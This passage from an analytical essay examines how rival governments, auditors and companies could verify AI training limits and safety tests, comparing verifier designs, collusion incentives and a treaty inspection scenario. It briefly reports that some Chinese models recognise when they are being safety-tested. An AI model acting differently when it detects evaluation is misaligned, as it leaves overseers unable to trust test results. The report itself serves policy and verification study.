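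Both findings serve a rival government's interests, since it can use the low score to argue that the other country is behind and the weak safeguards to argue that its models are dangerous. The findings may still be true, and UK AISI's participation makes them more credible because Britain has less to gain from embarrassing Moonshot.

### Comparing CAISI with other testers

UK AISI had also estimated how far models with published weights lagged behind the best models at hacking. According to The Decoder, it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. CAISI described a growing gap of about eight months. The difference does not prove that CAISI exaggerated. UK AISI measured only hacking, used results up to February 2026, and cautioned that its estimate might not hold after the latest jumps in ability. It also compared published with unpublished models from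 any country, rather than Chinese with American models.

METR has independently tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. It has no national lead to defend, so its results are a useful check on a government's. They are not a direct test of the eight-month figure, however, because METR usually estimates time horizons instead of averaging exam scores. A Chinese official might also point out that METR is American and depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models.

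A Chinese institute would find it harder to test the leading American models. It could run gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, but it could test the strongest models only with the developer's permission or through the public versions, which have safeguards on. Developers that publish their weights therefore get more scrutiny from foreign governments than those that don't, which gives a developer that fears bad publicity another reason to keep its weights secret.

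Some models recognise when they are being tested, and having their weights does not solve this problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports this behaviour in DeepSeek V4 Pro and an earlier Kimi model. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That may well be true, but it also lets a rival dismiss a good result as proof that the test was inadequate while still citing a bad one as proof of danger.

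Even credible, more accurate tests of Chinese models may do little to reassure American officials who are considering a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many Americans still see China as catching up or winning, although evaluations over the past year have consistently put its models behind. She thinks fear of losing a race leads people to believe selective evidence.

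### Accusations of copying

All these tests used released models, so nobody had to decide whether to let a rival see a training run. CAISI's tests could not have shown whether DeepSeek had kept to a limit on computing power. A rival would need much more access to check that, and accusations of copying make developers less likely to grant it.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House committee's November report recommended penalizing those who extract capabilities illicitly. The report has a classified annex, so the public cannot see all the committee's evidence.

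To the host, a safety test can look a lot like distillation, because in both cases one customer sends many prompts and keeps the answers. The main set of conversations in Anthropic's 2025 tests would contain about 26,000 replies from the model under test (1,000 conversations with 16 replies each and 250 with 40). The 30,000 or so trials needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 failure rate would give a competitor 30,000 answers to train on. A limit on prompts strict enough to prevent copying might therefore also prevent the verifier from finding rare failures.

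The host could reduce this risk by showing the rival only scores, or short answers without the model's reasoning. But the rival would then lack the evidence it needs to spot a grader error like the one OpenAI found. It might also miss signs that the model had recognised the test.

A Chinese developer accused of distillation could clear its name by opening its training records, but its accusers would be the most interested readers, and they might learn how it trains good models with fewer or older chips. If it refuses, they may take the refusal as a confession. The developer might agree to show the records to someone else, but an American company that believed the accusation could still suspect that the records were false.

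### Why rivals might go easy on each other

Two companies that test each other regularly may learn to keep quiet about each other's flaws, which departs from the assumption so far that rivals want to find fault. Suppose that in each round of testing, both find an embarrassing flaw in the other's model. Publishing the other's flaw brings a company three units of new business, and having its own flaw published loses it five. Each company therefore loses two units if both publish and nothing if both stay silent.

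In a single exchange, each company does better by publishing, whatever the other does. In repeated exchanges, a company that publishes when both have been silent gains three units now, but loses two in each later round if the other company responds by publishing every time. Silence is then the better choice if the company expects at least 1.5 more rounds, which it will if the chance of another round after each one is at least 60 per cent. A permanent testing programme between two competitors could therefore produce weaker reports than a single exercise.

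The companies may also gain less from publishing than they do in this example. A frightening discovery about one company's model could send customers to its competitor, but it could also lead to stricter rules for everyone or make customers distrust AI in general. Companies are probably most tempted to stay silent about flaws that both their models share. Rivals may also be each other's customers, as OpenAI was when its staff used Claude for coding, and fear of losing access to a useful product could make either company more careful about what it publishes.

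When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both published unfavorable findings. Anthropic described in some detail how GPT-4.1 had helped simulated terrorists, and OpenAI reported Claude's high refusal rates. But neither report alleged that the other company had broken a rule or a promise, and neither put a product launch at risk. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how the companies would behave if a bad report could stop a competitor from releasing a model. Relations between them have also worsened. Fortune reports that Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", and that he and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit. Such hostility makes the companies less likely to secretly agree to overlook each other's faults, but it also makes exaggerated accusations more likely and gives both a reason to refuse the next exchange.

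Competition law could deter both collusion and legitimate testing between rivals. It generally forbids competitors to divide up a market or agree to hold back products, and companies that secretly agreed to hide safety problems could face prosecution or lawsuits. But lawyers may also worry about legitimate testing if the companies share details of unreleased models or discuss delaying a launch after finding a problem. A cautious company would then limit the exchange to models already on sale, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. A regulator that wanted rivals to test unreleased models would probably have to specify what they may share and require them to report serious findings to it directly, so that they could not bargain over which ones to publish.

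## Can impartial and rival verifiers be combined?

An auditor who goes easy on the host and a rival who is quick to accuse it tend to make opposite mistakes, so a regulator could learn more by hearing from both. In the earlier example with invented figures, 200 of 1,000 hosts had broken the compute limit. The auditor accused 70 per cent of the guilty hosts and 5 per cent of the innocent ones, while the rival accused 95 per cent of the guilty and 30 per cent of the innocent. The table shows what happens if both verifiers check every host and their errors are independent, meaning that the auditor is no more likely to miss a breach when the rival has missed it.

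| Reports | Hosts in breach | Clean hosts | Chance of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear the host | 3 | 532 | About 0.6% |
| Auditor accuses, rival clears | 7 | 28 | 20% |
| Rival accuses, auditor clears | 57 | 228 | 20% |
| Both accuse the host | 133 | 12 | About 92% |

If both verifiers give a clean report, the regulator's estimate of the chance of a breach falls from 20 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A clean report from the auditor alone would lower it to 7 per cent, and one from the rival alone to 2 per cent. If the verifiers disagree, the estimate stays at 20 per cent, because their biases in this example are equal and opposite. They disagree on 320 of the 1,000 hosts, so a combined system needs some way to settle disputes.

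The verifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent if both rely on the same evidence. Suppose 20 of the 200 guilty hosts fool both verifiers with the same forged logs. The chance of a breach after two clean reports is then about 4 per cent, and a third verifier who read the same logs would not help. The rival would help more by bringing evidence that the host did not supply, such as satellite images or records of chip sales.

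A shared sponsor can do similar damage. If the auditor depends on the rival's government for money and repeats whatever it says, two accusations are no stronger evidence than the rival's alone, and the chance of breach is 44 per cent instead of 92. If the host has leverage over both verifiers and the rival copies the auditor, the chance of breach is still 7 per cent after two clean reports. Allies who work together can also share mistakes. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two separate studies.

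### Who can raise the alarm?

A regulator could act when either verifier accuses a host, or only when both do. If it acts on one accusation, it catches 197 of the 200 guilty hosts but also acts against 268 of the 800 innocent ones. If it requires two, it catches 133 guilty hosts and acts against only 12 innocent ones. Acting on a single accusation therefore catches 64 more guilty hosts but wrongly targets 256 more innocent ones. That is worth it only if missing a guilty host is more than four times as bad as acting against an innocent one.

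In this example, requiring two accusations deters violations as much as requiring one. If the regulator punishes every host that receives the required number of accusations, breaking the limit raises a host's risk of punishment by 65 percentage points under either rule, from 33.5% to 98.5% when one accusation is enough and from 1.5% to 66.5% when two are needed. It therefore makes sense to let one verifier trigger an inspection, but to punish a host only if both verifiers accuse it or there is much stronger evidence. Inspectors would still have to visit 465 hosts, more than half of them innocent. A yearly quota on inspections, like the one in New START, would make the rival save its requests for its strongest cases.

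The rule has the opposite effect when a host needs permission. If both verifiers must clear a model before training can continue, either one can stop it, and a rival may be tempted to stop everything. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with chips that need a digital licence to run at full capability. If several parties hold keys and all must sign, each has a veto, and destroying one key could prevent any further licences. The paper therefore recommends considering rules that don't require unanimous consent. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a quorum of parties should approve changes to any rules built into chips. A quorum would let other countries break a tie between the two rivals, but the rivals would then argue about which countries should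 get a vote.

### Five designs

Governments could combine the two kinds of verifier in several ways. The table compares three combinations with the two simpler arrangements familiar from arms control.

| Design | Who detects a breach | Who sees secrets | Who decides a dispute | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states inspect each other | Their inspectors and intelligence agencies | The rival | The two governments | Relations worsen and inspections stop |
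| One international agency | Its staff, with tips from governments | Its staff | A board of member states | It misses undeclared sites, or members block action |
| A joint agency of the two states, backed by an international one | The rival's inspectors, with international staff checking too | Both groups of inspectors | The joint agency, then the international board | The two states overlook each other's breaches and the international staff miss them |
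| Domestic auditors whose evidence a rival can recheck | The auditors, or the rival if the evidence doesn't add up | The auditors; the rival sees hashes, proofs and selected results | The host's regulator, then the two governments | The auditors leave something out of the evidence |
| Sealed facilities with jointly built equipment and inspectors from both sides | Automated checks, and inspectors where those are not enough | The machines and a few closely controlled people | A body named in the agreement | The equipment has a hidden flaw, or the host trains elsewhere |

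ABACC is an example of the joint agency in the table, but Brazil and Argentina had largely given up on a bomb before they founded it. Two AI rivals might never reach that point. A joint agency would also give each side's inspectors regular access to the other's data centres, which either government might refuse.

Using domestic auditors would keep foreign inspectors out. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification, because the verifying state relies on an institution in the host country. They note that international bodies already check whether countries have put common standards for aviation, shipping and finance into their own laws. States can also send experts to review one another's systems, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do to combat money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct inspection, which gives more reliable information, and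 hosts to prefer indirect verification, which protects their secrets.

As a compromise, the rival could recheck the auditors' evidence. The auditors would publish hashes of all their records, and the rival would choose a random sample for a trusted machine to check. This would miss anything the auditors had never recorded, just as re-running a declared training run would miss anything undeclared.

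The United States may soon have more auditors who could do this work. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the companies in the White House Accord also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance. The announced milestones do not include giving a foreign government evidence to recheck.

### People inside a sealed facility

Sealed facilities could be used with any of the other four designs, because they allow secret evidence to be examined whoever runs the inspections. Harack and colleagues propose building them in a neutral country. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it feared an attack. Most of the testing would be automated.

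If the rival raised a doubt that no automated test could resolve, a human assessor could look at material the host had agreed to show. Unlike a fixed test, the assessor could follow up on a strange training record. The assessor would send out only a yes or no for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. The rival would have to accept the answer without hearing the reasons, so it would probably want a say in choosing the assessor.

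The host would worry mainly about what the assessor remembers, because engineers can't wipe a person's memory as they can a computer's. Harack and colleagues suggest banning former assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

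Larger neutral data centres could also discourage countries from leaving an agreement. If both countries moved some of their training there, a country that withdrew would have to leave chips behind. Both could move more chips in step as trust grew. The host country might seize a data centre, so several sites in different countries would be safer. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

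### Auditors who assume the host is lying

A third-party verifier can also adopt a rival's suspicions. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has taken on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; online access to versions of the model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
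| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, company records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large hidden runs if the compute accounts are good enough | Deception that corrupts the monitoring system; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
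| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception by a host with plenty of money | New methods of evasion; compromised chip supplies | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for whatever they cannot see. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and check that the tested model is the one in use, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors no longer need most of this trust, but the audit still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

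At AAL-4, auditors assume the host is trying to fool them. They take hardware apart to look for tampering, pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing, and have people attack the verification system. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and think it may eventually be necessary for verifying cooperation between the United States and China. They also want the audit teams to share no dependencies. If the teams achieved this, their errors would be closer to independent, as the 0.6 per cent figure requires.

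An auditor can work under a rival's assumptions without having a rival's motives. If it depends on the host, it may follow every AAL-4 procedure and still give the host the benefit of the doubt when a result is unclear. Random assignment and independent funding, which helped in Gujarat, would therefore still matter, as would the auditor's nationality. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 will probably need government involvement and may need auditors from more than one country, in which case the rival could supply one of the teams.

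When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. If large investments came soon, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both dates. The longer agreements that companies made with METR and Apollo Research later in 2026 seem closest to AAL-2, since they give outsiders months of access to internal records and some staff.

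### A suspected undeclared run

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set computing threshold. Covered companies keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat compares the records with chip inventories and can request access to a suspicious site. Suppose countries A and B adopt this system with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also require a model to pass an agreed evaluation before its training exceeds the threshold.

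Country B secretly starts a run on 25,000 chips like those in the running example. They perform 8.64 × 10²³ operations a day, so the run will pass the limit on day 116. With invented but fairly quick deadlines, the case might go like this:

1. On day 60, A's satellites find an undeclared building that gives off about as much heat as 35 megawatts of computing would. A spends a week comparing the images with electricity data and chip sales.
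2. On day 67, A raises the matter in a confidential joint commission. B replies five days later that the building only answers customers' questions.
3. On day 72, A uses one of its yearly inspection requests. The secretariat checks that the request concerns covered chips but does not ask A to identify any spies.
4. On day 77, inspectors from A and a neutral country count the chips and attach A's own current probes. Over three days, the readings look like training.
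5. On day 80, B hands over hashes of its training transcript. A chooses 60 of its 10,000 segments at random, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips re-runs them in about 12 days.

By day 92, more than three weeks before the run reaches the limit, the inspectors know that the building is running a large training job and have checked part of B's account of it. B can declare the run and submit a checkpoint for evaluation in a sealed facility, using questions that both sides wrote. The treaty should set a deadline and a passing score beforehand, or A could delay the run indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests.

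If A had found the building on day 90, the same steps would have ended around day 125, after the run had passed the limit. The treaty could prevent this by having B slow the network links between groups of chips as soon as inspectors arrive. B could keep answering customers if it is telling the truth, but a large training run would almost stop. This would disrupt an honest host much less than turning off the whole building.

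Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the chips themselves to block forbidden runs. In a design that Ammann helped propose, a secure processor beside each chip could halt training until the model had passed the required tests. That would remove the time pressure, but engineers would first have to build the design at scale, and it could not stop a run on older chips that lack the processor.

The inspectors' findings could also support B. But if A accuses as readily as the rival in the example, a clearance from neutral inspectors with the auditor's error rates only brings the chance of breach back down to 20 per cent, which is unlikely to satisfy A. B should therefore want A's own people to take the measurements.

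Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two companies in B each ran 6 × 10²⁵ operations and combined the results into one model. B has broken the limit under one reading of the treaty but has two legal runs under another. Daley says that governments must decide how to count such cases, how large a hidden run the system must be able to detect, and how quickly. He wants them to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. A secretariat that gave A and B equal votes could easily deadlock over whether a breach had occurred. A panel with a neutral chair could decide that question and leave the penalty to the governments.

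Opponents of the agreement might also cite every imaginable way of cheating as an argument against it. Daley compares this to the nuclear test-ban negotiations, in which critics pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the construction. To limit such arguments over AI, Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel try to defeat the verification methods beforehand, with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication.

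### What the United States and China have agreed

Nothing close to this treaty exists. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, but only Beijing initially announced this as a formal outcome, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

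The talks may cover model testing, though not necessarily testing by the other side. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging practices could help them agree on a common test later, but it would not give either country evidence that the other's companies had run the test properly.

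Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any agreement on verifying training runs or safety evaluations.

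The two presidents also chose a subject that is especially hard to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a very limited extent now, and still only to a limited extent after five years of serious work. They think that rules for computing in data centres, which nobody could verify today, could become verifiable in that time. They think this even though they assume that developers will be able to spread training across small sites and that governments will use AI for secret work.

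### Research before an agreement

Supporters of verification research want it to start before governments have decided what to limit. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse cite an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Better verification could address that concern, though not every objection to a pause.

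Designing chips with new security features and replacing those already in use would also take years. If governments waited for a crisis before ordering them, they would have to rely on what inspectors could do with existing equipment. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo wants several teams to build systems for verifying different claims, so that governments have a choice. It builds such systems itself and would benefit from funding for them.

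Researchers from the two countries have already begun to work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published in late November, discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to develop equipment that both countries would trust. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper commits neither government to anything, but engineers from both countries would have to cooperate like this before either government could rely on shared equipment.

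Some supporters want much more than research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research until development could proceed safely. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the two countries should create time for efforts to control AI to catch up with its abilities.

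Neither government has agreed to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would stifle the technology, though he said it needed careful watching. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue must not move towards global governance. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

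China's public language is milder. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This account mentions no limit on development, and Bessent says China is trying to build its own supply of advanced chips. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse report that leaders in both governments have indicated they see themselves in an arms race.

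A government that opposes limits has some reason not to fund tools that would make limits practical. It might still accept a system that only gave warning. Under the agreement Daley describes, each country could train models as large as it liked, provided it declared the largest runs and allowed some monitoring. The agreement would not slow either country down, but it would let inspectors from both sides practise checking the same data centres before they had to enforce a limit.
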